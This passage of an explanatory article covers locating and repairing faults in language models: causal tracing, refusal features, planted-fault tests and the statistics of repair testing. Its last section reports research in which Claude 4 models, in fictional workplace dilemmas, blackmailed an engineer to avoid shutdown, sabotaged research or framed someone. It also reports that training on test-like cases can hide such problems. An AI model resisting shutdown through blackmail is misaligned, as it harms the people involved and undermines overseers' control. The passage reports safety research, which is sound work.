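- **Activation steering** adds the fault's internal vector during training, for the same reason.

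All four methods could reduce the planted faults, but token filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence. OpenAI could filter out sentences about goblins because particular words identify them, but no similar list of words would identify poor judgement.

### Locating the error inside the model

Researchers can also look for the part of the model that produces an error. Meng and colleagues traced facts to parts of a model by adding noise to a subject's name and then restoring one internal vector at a time. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that the layer where this tracing locates a fact gives almost no guidance about which layer to edit.

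The experiment used 652 facts that GPT-J stated correctly. For each fact and layer, the researchers compared the strength of the tracing result with how well ROME changed the fact at that layer. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

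ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. However, the results were similar when the researchers measured success on paraphrases or the effect on neighbouring facts. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and using other editing methods, and tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Information about a fact may build up over many layers, so an edit in one layer could override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the error came from the edited layer.

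Tracing an error does sometimes show where to fix it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would achieve. They traced the drop to an internal feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

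Changing the suspected part largely removed the error, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than tracing alone. But the researchers present the work as preliminary. The feature may also be needed elsewhere, so suppressing it permanently could weaken refusals that developers want to keep.

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain in full what happens inside models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes finding what influenced the model's decision in recent incidents of unwanted behavior. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

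*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a language model's internal vectors into text. One model is trained to describe a vector in words, and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. The descriptions helped Anthropic diagnose behavior in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In tests on a model with a planted fault, automated investigators did better with the tool and sometimes succeeded without seeing the training data. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful explanations, so investigators have to check the descriptions by other means.

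Tests on planted faults may also overstate how well these tools work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the way researchers train a fault into a model strongly affects how easily the tools find it. Faults mixed into realistic post-training may be harder to find than those added afterwards, and most accidental faults arise during ordinary post-training.

### Designing a test of the repair

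Developers can test a repair even if they are unsure of the cause. If they have trained a model to stop naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, a sound test would include several kinds of question that they did not use in the repair.

| Kind of question | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in other words | Which city is Australia's capital? | Canberra |
| A question whose answer depends on the corrected fact | What is the capital of the country where Uluru is? | Canberra |
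| A lookalike with a different answer | What is the capital of New South Wales? | Sydney |
| Unrelated questions | A random sample of what users ask | No right answer becomes wrong |

Testers should ask each question several times, with the settings users will have, and compare the answers one by one. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) tracked individual questions through further training of medical models that interpret images, and found substantial gains and losses even though the averages barely changed.

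The number of questions limits what a test can show. If a repair breaks a share *p* of all answers, the chance that *n* randomly chosen questions reveal no breakage is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fix breaks 1% of answers, a test of 300 questions has a 4.9% chance of finding no broken ones. A tester who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the breakage rate is below about 1%. If users ask a million such questions a day, the fix could still be breaking nearly 10,000 answers a day. The table shows how many tests with no failures are needed to rule out rates above a given level with the same confidence.

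| Failure rate is below | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same numbers apply to paraphrases. Even if five rewordings all produce the right answer, the error could easily remain in a tenth of all wordings, because a random sample of five would miss it 59% of the time. A sample of 29 would miss it less than 5% of the time. Running one wording hundreds of times measures the reliability of that wording only. The percentages assume a random sample, and paraphrases written by a language model may not resemble what users type.

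A tester will almost always find some broken answers, because retraining breaks some by chance, as the Amazon team's retrained copies of BERT showed. The test therefore also needs a control model, trained in the same way but without the repair. If the control breaks 3% of answers and the repaired model breaks 4%, the best estimate of the repair's harm is one percentage point. But a test would need about 5,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the two models break answers independently.

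Even a repair that passes all these tests may leave the original fault in the weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. If correcting an ordinary fact works similarly, the old answer could return when a question is worded unusually or after a later update.

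### A repair that passed only familiar tests

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 models, when placed in fictional workplace dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three possible causes: safety training that accidentally rewarded such behavior, a side effect of other training, or safety training that didn't cover these situations.

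They concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used software tools. They suspect that the model treated an unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. Rewording one dilemma supported this, as Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the text gave the AI a name other than Claude.

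The obvious fix was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after this training, averaged over tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
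| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two repairs did equally well on these tests. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits, even though its training looked much less like the original tests.

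Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases similar to a test can make a problem harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations very different from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

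The quality of the advice on ethical dilemmas also mattered. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training. The researchers don't fully understand why their most successful methods work. They also acknowledge that the audits cover a limited set of situations, so Claude could still behave harmfully in untested ones.
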